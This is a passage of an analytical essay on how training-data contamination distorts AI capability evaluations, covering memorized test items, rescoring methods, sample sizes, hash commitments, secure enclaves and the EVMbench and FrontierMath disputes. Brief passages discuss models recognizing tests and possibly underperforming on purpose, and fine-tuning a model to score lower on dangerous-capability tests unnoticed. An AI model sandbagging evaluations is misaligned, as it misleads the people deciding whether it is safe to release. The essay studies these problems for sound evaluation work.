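Recent examples mostly report scores only on problems released after the model's knowledge cutoff. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, which has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, on the 49 problems in the June 2026 release of ArXivMath, a test that draws its problems from new research papers. The model scored 90.8% without tools. The model's card gives no score on matching earlier problems, so readers cannot tell how much exposure would have added. With only 49 problems, the sampling error could also be as much as 8 points in either direction.

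*Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) treats contamination as ruled out for Claude Opus 4.8's score of 96.7 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, up from 69.3 for the previous model, because the exam began on 21 March 2026, after the model's training data ended. This is reasonable for the exam problems themselves if the stated cutoff date covers every stage of training, but the model may still have trained on older problems that closely resemble them.

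### Altered variants

Instead of writing a new test, an evaluator can change the existing items and see whether the score falls. The change should alter the correct answer, because a model that has memorized the original answer may still get a reworded question right. In Singh's results, exposure raised Mistral 7B's SQL score by 3.22 points on the original tasks and 3.21 on the paraphrases. An evaluator who compared those two versions would have found almost no difference and might have wrongly concluded that exposure had no effect.

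Altering the answer can also make an item harder. In the earlier yeast-dough item, the evaluator could ask which bowl rises second most. The correct answer becomes 20 °C, so a model that repeats the memorized "35 °C" will get it wrong. But ranking the bowls takes more knowledge than picking the one that rises most, so a model that had never seen the original would probably make more mistakes too. The evaluator can check whether the new version is harder by giving both versions to people, or to a model known not to have trained on the original.

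Anthropic used altered items for CharXiv Reasoning, a test about charts in research papers. Anthropic reports in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that it found most of the test's question-and-answer pairs in the training data, even though it had filtered out the images. Staff rewrote 100 items by hand to change the answer but keep the difficulty about the same. For instance, they asked for the second-lowest series in a chart instead of the second-highest.

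Claude Mythos Preview scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro. Anthropic concluded that memory was unlikely to have contributed meaningfully to the score. If that is right, the test had a high c but little inflation, perhaps because the question and answer are of limited use without the chart. But since models from three companies all did better on the rewritten items, those items may be a little easier, which could hide a few points of inflation.

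### Rescoring without the suspect items

A developer can also drop the items that a detector flags and recalculate the score. This biases the result if the detector only flags items that the model solved, as many detectors for programming tasks do. They look for copies of the reference solution, and an attempt that copies it usually passes.

Suppose a test has 500 items, 200 of which were in the model's training data. At the rates from the first example, the model solves 160 of the exposed items and 90 of the 300 unseen ones, for a score of 50%. If the developer removes all 200 exposed items, the score is 90 out of 300, or 30%, which is the correct figure. If the developer removes only the 160 exposed items that the model solved, the other 40 still count as failures, and the score is 90 out of 340, or 26.5%, which is too low.

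False alarms push the score down as well. A model that has never seen the test might solve 300 of the 500 items, and some of its solutions will resemble the reference because some problems have few sensible fixes. If the detector wrongly flags 45 of these solutions, the rescored result is 255 out of 455, and the score drops from 60% to 56% although there was no inflation to remove. A detector that misses exposed items leaves some of the inflation in place.

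Anthropic handled some of these problems when it analyzed Claude Mythos Preview on three versions of SWE-bench, including SWE-bench Verified, the set that OpenAI audited. A Claude model compared each solution with the reference solution and estimated the probability of memorization. It looked for signs such as identical comments, and Anthropic told it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A second check searched for copied comments. Anthropic then removed every task that either check had flagged for any model in the comparison, including its older models, so the removals were not limited to tasks that the new model had solved.

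Anthropic also repeated the rescoring at every possible cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of each test, and Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The lead stayed substantial at every cut-off, although the results became erratic once fewer than about 30 tasks remained. Anthropic concluded that memorization did not explain the improvement, and cited similar gains on internal tests that were not in the training data.

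The results also show a sign of memorization. As Anthropic added the suspect tasks back, the older models' scores fell while Claude Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. The company acknowledges that the new model may have memorized some of the harder tasks, which the older models could not solve on their own.

A lead that remains after filtering may still come from memorization, because a noisy detector leaves many memorized items in the test. kmdupr33's *anthropic-error* simulates 500 tasks, of which an older model solves about 80%. A newer model also solves about half of the tasks that the older one failed, and the program raises the memorization rating of every task in that group. The newer model's entire 10-point lead therefore comes from tasks with raised ratings. With these settings, removing every task rated above 0.7 would still leave a lead of about 4.5 points on average, since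 roughly a third of the raised ratings remain below the cut-off. The size of the drop is therefore more informative than whether a lead remains. The simulated lead shrinks by more than half, whereas Anthropic describes a wide lead that narrowed by at most 3.5 points.

Anthropic designed its analysis to compare models, but a danger threshold requires an accurate score for each model. If both models' scores are inflated by 10 points, the difference between them is still correct, but either score could be on the wrong side of the threshold. For a rule-out claim, the developer has to publish the model's corrected score and its uncertainty.

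Developers do not always publish that figure. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, it said in a footnote that the model's improvement on SWE-bench held after excluding tasks with signs of memorization. *incomparable swe bench pro scores*, a post on a personal website, criticizes the company for reporting 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro without identifying the flagged tasks or giving the score without them. The SWE-bench section of the later card for Claude Opus 5 reports 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified but gives no score with such tasks excluded.

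Run-time leakage is easier to correct, because the evaluator can block the leak and run the item again. Anthropic did this for BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, in a revision of its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. An improved check flagged 11 solutions from one configuration. With the leaks blocked, the model still solved 8 of those problems, so the score fell by only 0.24 points. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points. Evaluators have no equally simple way to block what a model learned in training, so they usually cannot find out how many flagged items it would have solved anyway.

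### How many items a comparison needs

Even without any of these biases, chance can produce a large gap between two small sets of items. Suppose a model gets 62% on 100 exposed items and 50% on 100 equally hard fresh ones. The standard error of the 12-point gap is:

√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100 + 0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.070, or 7.0 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −2 to 26 points. The result is compatible with no effect and with an effect twice the size observed.

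To plan a comparison, the evaluator decides how small a gap it needs to detect and how often it is willing to miss one. For two separate sets of items, with success rates near 50%, a common rule for the number of items in each set is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 ÷ d²

Here d is the gap as a fraction. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning the comparison will detect a real gap of size d four times out of five.

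| Real gap | Items needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 20 points | About 100 |
| 10 points | About 390 |
| 5 points | About 1,570 |
| 2 points | About 9,800 |

GSM1k was large enough to detect only the larger gaps. With 1,200 items in each set and scores around 80%, the margin of error on the gap is about 3 points, so an 8-point gap can be distinguished from chance but a 2-point gap cannot. A specialist biology test with 200 items is too small to reliably detect even a 5-point gap this way.

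Score inflation is harder to detect when only some of a test's items are exposed. If 10% of the items are exposed and the model does 50 points better on them, the overall score rises by only 5 points. An evaluator who doesn't know which items are exposed must compare the whole test with a fresh one, and needs about 1,570 items in each to detect that 5-point difference. If the evaluator could identify the exposed items, about 16 of them and 16 fresh ones would be enough to detect the 50-point difference.

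Comparing each item with its own altered version also requires far fewer items than comparing two separate sets, because the two versions share most of their difficulty. The evaluator counts how often the model solves one version but not the other. If that happens for 20% of the pairs, about 620 pairs are enough to detect a 5-point gap, while separate sets would need 1,570 items each. Total scores alone don't show this count. Sun and colleagues point out that two models can have the same accuracy while solving completely different items, and the same is true of one model on two versions of a test.

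Even with pairing, a small set gives an imprecise estimate. Anthropic's CharXiv comparison used 100 pairs. If the two versions gave different results in 20 of them, the margin of error would be about 9 points. Even if Claude Mythos Preview had scored 2 points higher on the rewritten items, the comparison would then have been compatible with almost 7 points of inflation on the originals.

Evaluators can reduce the noise further by running each item several times, which averages out luck in individual answers. Singh ran each version of each task 16 times per model. With 1,024 tasks of each type, this gave margins of error from about 0.4 points for Mistral 7B on SQL to 1.5 points for the same model on Python. But repetition does not remove error that comes from the choice of items. If the 100 fresh questions happen to be harder than the 100 old ones, the gap in scores will partly reflect that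 difference in difficulty, even if each question is run 16 times.

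## Which way exposure pushes a safety conclusion

Measuring score inflation takes many items and a good comparison, and a developer often has neither. It may still know the direction of the error. If exposure to test items can only help a model, a low score on a public test is at least as reassuring as the same score on a secret one. The developer could then make a rule-out claim without knowing how many items had leaked:

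1. Exposure can raise a model's score but never lower it.
2. The model scored below the threshold.
3. Therefore it would also have scored below the threshold on unseen items.

The first premise is that c(q − p) in the earlier formula is never negative. A model that scores 58% against a threshold of 65% would then score at most 58% on equally hard unseen items, whatever c and q are.

Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks to rule out certain capabilities in its models. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic explains that if a model failed these tasks, the company could be confident that the model lacked skills it would probably need to speed up AI research. Leaked solutions would have made failure less likely, so a failure despite them would have been stronger evidence that the model lacked those skills.

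However, the argument works only when the score is low, and low scores are becoming rare. Claude Opus 5 exceeds the top human thresholds on all but two of those tasks, and Anthropic no longer relies on the tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the model scored 59%, while experts averaged 22.1%. Eight months earlier, Anthropic wrote in the card for Claude Opus 4.5 that confident rule-outs were getting harder, partly because the model was doing so well on the tests used to make them.

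### How a public test can produce a score that is too low

Models can often tell when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Recognizing a test is presumably easier for a model that trained on the test's files. When Anthropic assessed the alignment of Claude Opus 5, it found elevated levels of test awareness, though its monitoring found no case of the model underperforming on purpose.

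Refusals are a more ordinary cause. A public set of weapons questions is convenient material for teaching a model what to refuse. After such training, the model may refuse the questions on the test and still answer new ones. Suppose it knows the answers to 70% of all questions of this kind, its refusal training covered 40% of the test, and it now refuses half of those items. Its score is:

0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.56

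The developer sees 56%, which is below a threshold of 65%, although the model would score 70% on unseen items.

Testing a copy that does not refuse solves most of this. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should publish results from both before and after they add safeguards. Testing a model with safeguards gives only a lower bound on the harm it could do, because attackers can talk the model out of its refusals, fine-tune them away or steal the weights. Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025 and found that few covered both versions. Meta had described some cyber tests as run "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests.

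The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists the elicitation methods that eight developers reported for models released in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI reported using helpful-only versions, which lack the usual training to refuse. The institute lists other methods for Google DeepMind, such as tools and repeated attempts, and none for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. If one of those last five published a low score on a weapons test, readers could not tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or had refused to share it.

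A developer can also lower the score by removing knowledge. It might filter hazardous documents out of the training data, or train the finished model to forget certain material (unlearning). Either way, it has to decide what counts as hazardous, and a public test provides a ready-made list. Suppose a model scores 72% both on the test and on newly written questions from the same field. The developer then removes everything that resembles the test's questions from the training data and trains the model again. The model's score falls to 50% on the test but only to 68% on the new questions. A rule-out based on the test score would be wrong, because the model has kept most of the capability.

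The model never trained on these items, so strictly speaking they are not exposed. But the developer could make this mistake only because it had the items, so keeping them from the people who train the model protects against the mistake too.

In a 2025 call for research proposals, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked how easily someone could fine-tune a model to do worse on a dangerous-capability test without anyone noticing, and whether changes from fine-tuning carry over to other tests. The second question matters for honest developers too. If a drop in score carries over to tests that played no part in the filtering or fine-tuning, the developer has probably removed some of the capability; otherwise it has mostly changed the score on one test.

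Memorized answers can be wrong. A model that repeats a wrong answer from a forum reply loses a point it might otherwise have earned. This probably has little effect on most tests, but it matters more when evaluators alter old items so that the answer changes. If the model recalls the old answers, its score drops and understates what it can do.

A very low score on items known to be exposed is also a reason to suspect the test itself. If the answer key appeared hundreds of times in the training data and the model still scores 30%, the model may be refusing to answer, or the scoring program may be misreading its answers.

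The developer has most of the information needed to check the first premise. It knows whether it used the test to train refusals or filter data, and it can count refusals in the scored run. If it rules these out and has elicited the model well, exposure will nearly always raise the score. The hardest exception to rule out is a model that recognizes the test and underperforms on purpose, because it could look the same as a model that cannot do the task.

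### Other claims that depend on a score

Developers also use scores to support claims that can be less safe to rely on when the scores are inflated. The figures in this table are invented, and the danger threshold is 65% unless the table gives another.

| Claim | Public test | Unseen items | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is below the threshold | 58% | 50% | The claim is correct |
| The model is above the threshold | 71% | 60% | False alarm |
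| The new model is no more capable than the old one | New 58%, old 60% | New 56%, old 50% | The developer misses a 6-point rise |
| The new model is below a line set at the old model's score | New 55%, line 60% | New 55%, line 45% | The developer misses a 10-point rise |
| The safeguards stop at least 95% of harmful requests | 97% | 88% | Weak safeguards pass |

A false alarm costs the developer money and can block legitimate biologists from using the model, but it does not give the public access to a dangerous model. Developers sometimes accept these drawbacks. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The company finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Claude Opus 5 crosses this threshold, and applies the protections anyway. Under that policy, test scores inflated by a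 few points do not change the decision to apply protections.

Open Philanthropy wanted to fund tests that could "rule in" a risk, meaning that a good enough result would be compelling evidence that the model could cause serious harm. A high score cannot provide that evidence if the model might have recalled the answers.

When a developer compares two models, the error in the comparison depends on how much more exposure inflated one score than the other. In the table, exposure added 10 points to the old model's score and 2 to the new one's, so the new model looks slightly weaker even though it is stronger. A gap like this could arise if the developer cleaned the training data more thoroughly for the new model.

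Anthropic relied on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5 when it decided that Claude Opus 5 was below CB-2, its threshold for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated tests, or slightly better. Anthropic still judged Opus 5 less capable, partly because of a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to produce 30 protein designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, delivering 17 unranked designs the first time and none the second.

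Exposure is unlikely to explain this result, since the models had to plan and carry out a long project. The evidence is still thin because it comes from only three runs, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has not repeated the experiment at scale.

A threshold copied from an older model has the same weakness as a comparison, and it lasts longer. Suppose the developer considers an old model safe because nothing bad has happened in a year of use, and adopts its score of 60% as the threshold for later models. If 15 of those points came from recall, the threshold is 15 points too high for any model with clean training data, and the rule-out fails even though exposure never lowers a score. A threshold based on human performance avoids this problem, provided that the people had not seen the items either. For one of its biology tests, Anthropic compares models with 57 specialists who did the same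 task.

In a test of safeguards, a high score is evidence of safety. Public lists of harmful requests are obvious material for refusal training, and a model trained on them may refuse the listed requests but answer new ones. Exposure then raises the score, as the rule-out argument assumes, but it makes the developer too confident in the safeguards. xAI's refusal criterion has this weakness if the model was trained on the same restricted queries.

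Anthropic tests its cyber safeguards with an automated attacker that gets up to 400 calls and can rewrite its request each time the safeguards block it. This test is much harder to pass by recall than a fixed list of requests. But Anthropic also used automated attackers to produce training examples for the safeguards, and it does not explain how much the two sets differ. The outside testers reused the example tasks from an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 100 hours on them and completed one task, using a method that Anthropic does not expect to work widely.

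### When a memorized answer is a real capability

A correct answer helps the person who asked for it, however the model learned it. If the model memorized a page that explains a step beginners usually get wrong, a beginner who asks about that step will get it right. On this view, a developer that subtracts inflation from a weapons score is subtracting help that real users could get. Angulo and colleagues' definition of contamination leads to the same conclusion when the claim is only that a model can supply certain facts.

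The same is often true of cyberattacks, because many organisations run software with published flaws. The AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, since real networks have these weaknesses. Claude Opus 5 completed an attack on one of these networks in 8 of 10 attempts. A model that has memorised how to exploit an old flaw could do so on real networks where the flaw remains.

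A test is a sample of a much larger set of questions, and memorizing the sample doesn't help with the rest. Suppose a would-be attacker might ask any of 20,000 questions, and the test includes 200 of them. A model knows half of the answers in each set and has also memorized 40 more from the test. It scores 140 out of 200, or 70%, but it can answer only 10,040 of the 20,000 questions, or 50.2%. The 40 memorized answers are real knowledge, but they are a poor guide to how much the model could help someone who asks a different question.

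The gap grows when a task has many steps. If a model is right 95% of the time on single steps, and one mistake ruins the work, it completes ten independent steps about 60% of the time. If exposure added 10 points to the single-step rate and the real rate is 85%, it succeeds only about 20% of the time. Models can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, so they would complete real tasks more often than this. But in a trial with the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, the model's critical errors still left experts with unworkable protocols, even though they did much better than experts using previous models.

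Recall is also of limited use in troubleshooting. A model that has memorized "35 °C" can answer the yeast-dough question from the earlier example, but this does not help a baker whose dough is already at 35 °C and still flat. The cause might be old yeast or too much salt, and the model has to work it out from the details the baker describes, as it would for a failed laboratory procedure.

### The EVMbench audit

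Recall may also not help a model attack a new target, and EVMbench provides some evidence about this. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released the test on 18 February 2026. It covers smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. Models have to find known flaws, repair them, or use them to steal funds on an isolated copy of a blockchain. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that the test launched with 120 flaws from 40 security audits. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of those it attempted, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection rate, 45.6%.

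Less than two weeks later, the security company OpenZeppelin (2026) published an audit of EVMbench. Most of the code flaws used in the test came from public audit contests held in 2024 and 2025. The best models' training data ran to between May and August 2025, so they had probably trained on many of the contest reports. EVMbench prevents run-time leakage by blocking web access, and it includes a canary string so that developers can filter the test out of future training data, but neither measure removes what a model has already learned. OpenZeppelin claims only that exposure lowers the quality of the test, without necessarily giving the model every answer.

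The researchers then examined audits from after August 2025, where memorization was least likely, and found four flaws rated high severity that they consider impossible to exploit. Two of the attacks depend on a number wrapping around when it falls below zero, but the language version those contracts use prevents this automatically. A third would reuse a signature on a second network, but the contract ties each signature to one network. The fourth would cancel the same order twice, but the contract checks for this and prevents it.

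A wrong answer key can reward exposure. If the key lists a flaw that doesn't exist, a model that has memorized the mistaken report is marked correct for repeating it, while a skilled model that sees there is no flaw gets no credit. The errors also make it harder to get a clean score by dropping old items. Dropping the code collections from before August 2025 would leave only about four of the 40, and all four disputed flaws come from those.

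OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the audit. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now gives 117 flaws, down from 120 at launch, and an exploit score of 71.0%, down from 72.2%, without explaining the changes. OpenZeppelin disputed four flaws but the count fell by three, so the changes may be unrelated to the audit. OpenAI does not list training exposure among the limitations, although elsewhere on the page it describes the flaws as historical and publicly documented.

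*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested models on 22 newer targets, all real thefts that happened after mid-February 2026 and after the models were released. Five combinations of a model and its supporting software each tried to exploit all 22, and none of the 110 attempts succeeded. Detection went much better, with the best model finding 65% of the flaws, or 13 out of 20 according to The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close': BlockSec challenges EVMBench on AI auditing* (2026).

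The drop from 72% to zero cannot all be due to exposure, because the new task was harder. Models had to collect information from a copy of the live blockchain, prepare the attack and make a profit without hints. But the best detection score rose from 47.5% on the old flaws to 65% on the new ones. Each new theft involved a single flaw that a criminal had already found, which may have made the new flaws easier to detect. The comparison therefore cannot be used to estimate how much exposure inflated the scores on the old flaws.

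EVMbench's own experiments suggest one way that recall could help on old targets but not on new ones. Giving a model context from humans raised its exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%. A model that remembers an audit report may already have similar context, but nobody has written a report on a new target. This explanation is plausible, though Peng and colleagues did not test it.

They also found that one version of Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second at detecting the old flaws, with 37.5%, and last of eight on the new ones, with 30%. A difference in exposure could produce this change in ranking, but so could chance, since a score of 30% on about 20 incidents has a standard error of 10 points.

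OpenZeppelin and BlockSec (Zhou's employer) both sell security audits, so they have a commercial interest in showing that AI can't yet replace human auditors. The failed attempts are also weak evidence about current models, which have improved quickly. By July 2026, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 built working exploits in 221 of 250 attempts on flaws in the Firefox browser, though the model started from known crashes.

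### Blaming a high score on leaked items

OpenZeppelin questioned a high score that OpenAI had been happy to publish. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a high score is unwelcome, so the developer has a motive to raise the same doubts.

In the earlier example of a public biology test, the model scored 71% against a threshold of 65%. The developer could respond that the real figure is probably lower because the items had leaked, and this may well be true. But the items were already online when the developer chose the test, and it would probably have accepted a score of 58%. If it can accept every low score because exposure could only have raised it, and dismiss every high score because exposure may have raised it, no result would make it act.

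Correcting the score may not solve this. The developer might get 69% after dropping exact matches, 66% after dropping items found by embedding search, and 63% after dropping everything a memory detector flags. It can defend any of these scores, but only the last is below the threshold. A decision rule in the pre-registration can prevent the developer from choosing among them after seeing the results.

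The excuse is sometimes right, and a developer can support it by testing the model on new items. If the model scores 71% on the leaked questions and 55% on a large set of equally hard new ones, the developer has good evidence that recall raised the model's score above the threshold. The developer still has to explain why the recalled knowledge isn't dangerous in itself, which is easier when the test measures the ability to find new software flaws than when it measures knowledge of weapons.

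Anthropic let other evidence override benchmark scores when it assessed Claude Opus 4.5, although it did not blame contamination for the scores. The model had roughly reached the level at which benchmark tasks no longer offered a simple way to rule out that it could automate AI research. Anthropic still ruled out the capability, partly because it surveyed 18 employees who used the model heavily and none thought it could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. A model can't inflate such a survey by memorizing test items. But the respondents worked for the company that wanted to release the model, so outsiders may reasonably give their opinion less weight than a score.

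### Which current tests are public

A developer's choice of tests partly determines how easily it can use this excuse. Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) include public tests, private tests, and private tests built on public material.

| Test | Card | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Opus 4.5 | Security-competition problems | Public |
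| Part of LAB-Bench | Opus 4.5 | Laboratory biology | Public |
| SWE-bench Verified, hard tasks | Opus 4.5 | Software repair, as evidence about autonomy | Public |
| ExploitGym | Opus 5 | Turning 869 known flaws into attacks | Public |
| ExploitBench | Opus 5 | Exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Published test, known flaws |
| Firefox 147 | Opus 5 | Exploiting flaws in a browser | In-house test, flaws since fixed |
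| OSS-Fuzz | Opus 5 | Finding and exploiting flaws in open-source software | In-house test, public software |
| CyScenarioBench | Opus 5 | Multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | Private |
| Two tests with Dyno Therapeutics | Opus 5 | Designing RNA and predicting virus-shell assembly | Unpublished data |
| Three virology and DNA-screening tests | Opus 5 | Knowledge and tasks related to known biological weapons | Not stated in the card |

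Other developers have turned to public tests too, including the open-source EVMbench and the WMDP questions in xAI's draft framework.

An in-house test can still contain exposed material. Mozilla had fixed the Firefox flaws in the browser's next version, and Claude Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, so its training data may have included the fixes or articles about them. SWE-bench Verified has the same problem. The OSS-Fuzz test is less prone to it because the model has to find a flaw in a fully patched program without any clues.

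Anthropic is highly confident that its two tests with Dyno Therapeutics are uncontaminated, because neither the sequences nor the objectives have been published. That seems reasonable as long as material from earlier runs also stays out of training. In one version of the RNA test, Anthropic gave models eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. If a later model were trained on those reports, its training data would include part of the test.

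On CyScenarioBench, which its makers keep private to avoid contamination, Claude Opus 5 solved 33.7% of the challenges, compared with 24.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 47.0% for Mythos 5. The three models rank in the same order on ExploitGym and ExploitBench, so exposure probably doesn't fully explain their ranking on those tests. But the private result covers only nine challenges.

ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that measures general reasoning, shows how a partly private test can limit the damage from a mistake. Some of its items are public and others are semi-private. Anthropic first reported that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 only on the public training puzzles, but later corrected this to say that the training set had also included the public test puzzles. It replaced a chart of scores on the public test with scores from the semi-private set, which it had not trained on.

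Open Philanthropy asks makers of new tests to hold back a representative private set and measure how much scores on it differ from scores on the public items. The Claude Opus 5 card gives no such comparison for any of its biology or cyber tests. The public and private tests in the table measure different skills, so comparing their scores would not show how much exposure had raised scores on the public ones.

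## Using items the model cannot have seen

If a developer tests a model only on items it cannot have seen, nobody has to estimate how much recall raised the score. But unseen items are hard to combine with pre-registration. If the developer publishes the items in its plan, crawlers can collect them and later models may be trained on them. If it leaves them out, readers can't check that it ran the test it planned. For example, it could write 300 questions, look at the results, and report only the 200 that gave the lowest score.

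### Committing to hidden items

The developer can avoid most of this conflict by publishing a hash of the items. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. The procedure has six steps:

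1. The developer puts the items, answer key and scoring rules into one file.
2. It generates a salt, which is a random string of fixed length (32 bytes is plenty), and keeps it secret.
3. It joins the salt and the file and computes hash = SHA-256(salt + file).
4. It publishes the hash in its pre-registration, which gives the hash a date.
5. It runs the test.
6. It reveals the file and the salt, so that anyone can repeat step 3 and compare the result with the published hash.

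Cryptographers call this a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a paper on certifying models with cryptography, requires a commitment to be hiding, meaning it leaks nothing about the contents, and binding, meaning the developer cannot feasibly open it to a different file later.

Without the salt, the commitment would not hide short or predictable contents. If the developer committed separately to its danger threshold, a whole percentage, anyone could hash all 101 possible values and find the match. Someone with a leaked copy of the test could also hash it to confirm that it is genuine. Putting 32 random bytes in front prevents both until the developer reveals the salt.

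If the revealed file matches the hash, readers know that the developer did not change the items, answers or scoring rules after registration. They do not know whether the model trained on the items, because publishing a copy of the file does not change its hash. They also do not know who had read the items, which in the simplest case were written by the developer's own staff. Readers also need some evidence that the developer ran the test on this file, such as transcripts or a chance to repeat the run. The hash belongs in a registration that others can find, because a developer could otherwise commit to several tests in different places and reveal only the most convenient one.

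Revealing the file makes its items public, so the developer can't safely use them for the next model. The developer can keep most of them private by hashing each item separately with its own salt. After the test, an outside reader picks 20 of the 200 items at random, and the developer reveals only those. If the developer had swapped 20 items before the run, a reader who compares the revealed items with genuine transcripts would have about an 89% chance of catching at least one swap.

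The hash must also be committed before the run begins. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) reports four pre-registered studies of the software around small language models. In the fourth, Xu and Chen failed to commit one of the sets of hashes before the first call of the replication run. They logged this as a deviation and labelled all of that study's results descriptive, even though they had registered the study itself on time.

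*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes recording commitments on a blockchain, so that no single organisation can alter the record. An ordinary registry requires more trust in whoever runs it, but that seems minor compared with not knowing what the model trained on.

A related scheme keeps the questions public and hides only the answers. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes it for sensitive subjects such as bioterrorism, where a readable answer key could be harmful. An evaluator hashes the model's answer and compares the result with the published hash of the correct answer. The scheme leaves the questions exposed, and it works poorly when there are few possible answers. For the yeast-dough item used earlier, anyone could hash all four temperatures and find the right one. A salt would defeat tables of precomputed hashes, one of the attacks Bricman considers. But independent evaluators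 need the salt to check answers, and anyone who has it can still find the right answer to such an item by guessing.

### Where unseen items can come from

Besides fixing the items, the developer needs a source of items that the model could not have met.

| Source of items | Who could still leak them | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| An outside body writes and keeps them | The writers, the body's staff, and the developer if the questions pass through its servers | Expert fees, fewer test runs, less independent checking |
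| Somebody writes them after the training cutoff | The writers, and the developer if it trains the model further after the stated cutoff | New items for each model, poor comparison over time |
| A program generates them from a random seed drawn after the model is frozen | Nobody can leak the exact items before the draw, but anyone with the program can produce similar ones | Building the program, and a limited range of suitable skills |

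Angulo and colleagues distinguish five routes by which information about an answer can reach a model, and argue that a private test closes only the first, exposure to the item itself. The model may also have read the source the item is based on, learned about an event the item asks it to predict, or practised on so many similar items that it can answer from the pattern. Finally, it may find the answer during the test.

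### Outside custody

An outside body that holds private items has to show them to the model. It could send the questions through the developer's ordinary interface, but then they arrive on the developer's servers as readable text. The developer can promise not to store them. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out that such a promise requires trust and can also fail by accident. The outside body could instead run the model on its own computers, which is easy with an open model. However, Trask and colleagues know of no case in which the developer of a closed frontier model gave an outside evaluator an unprotected copy of the weights to keep a benchmark secret.

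They propose running the test in a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software it is running. The developer and the evaluator each check this hash against software they have agreed on, then send in the model and the questions through encrypted connections. The evaluator gets the overall results, and the enclave shuts down. Each side can also hide parts of its own code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

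A 2024 trial with the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic used GPT-2, an old model, and five rows of a biology dataset. For the new pilot, Trask and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, on private items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. They also used a private set of prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute. They say this kind of hardware protection adds less than 5% to the computing required.

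The privacy guarantee depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding against the user. In this pilot, Google owned the model and provided the cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the chip manufacturers not to collude with the company being tested. A third party's cloud would be better for a dangerous-capability evaluation, if the developer were willing to put its weights there.

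An enclave also cannot prove that the developer supplied the model it later releases. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes how a provider can commit to a model as it would to a file, which prevents it from switching models later. But in the certification workflow the paper illustrates, the provider sees the audit data before committing to the model, which would leave time to train on that data.

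Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that in private testing a central tester can become a bottleneck, that its fees put developers of open models at a disadvantage, and that secrecy makes independent verification harder. Outsiders found the wrong answers in EVMbench because they could read the items. Only the custodian and its reviewers could find such errors in a secret virology test.

### The FrontierMath dispute

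A developer can have access to a test that is kept secret from the public. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, previously unpublished mathematics problems. The best models at the time solved about 2% of them. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the test. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

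In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. He said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for transparency. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Epoch AI was preparing a set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

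Critics objected that nobody outside OpenAI could check a verbal promise. Their objection was reasonable even if OpenAI kept its word, because a developer can benefit from private items without training on them, either by using them to choose between model versions or by looking for training problems that cover the same techniques. But the dispute produced no direct evidence that OpenAI had done any of this, and a company that wants to measure its own progress has a reason to avoid contaminating its test.

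Epoch AI later tested the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10%. This score isn't directly comparable with the one OpenAI had announced, which was for a different version with more computing power, and the set of problems had also changed. Comparing a model's scores on the withheld and accessible problems would be more informative, but with only 50 withheld problems the result would be imprecise. If a model solved 25% of both 250 accessible problems and 50 withheld ones, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 percentage points.

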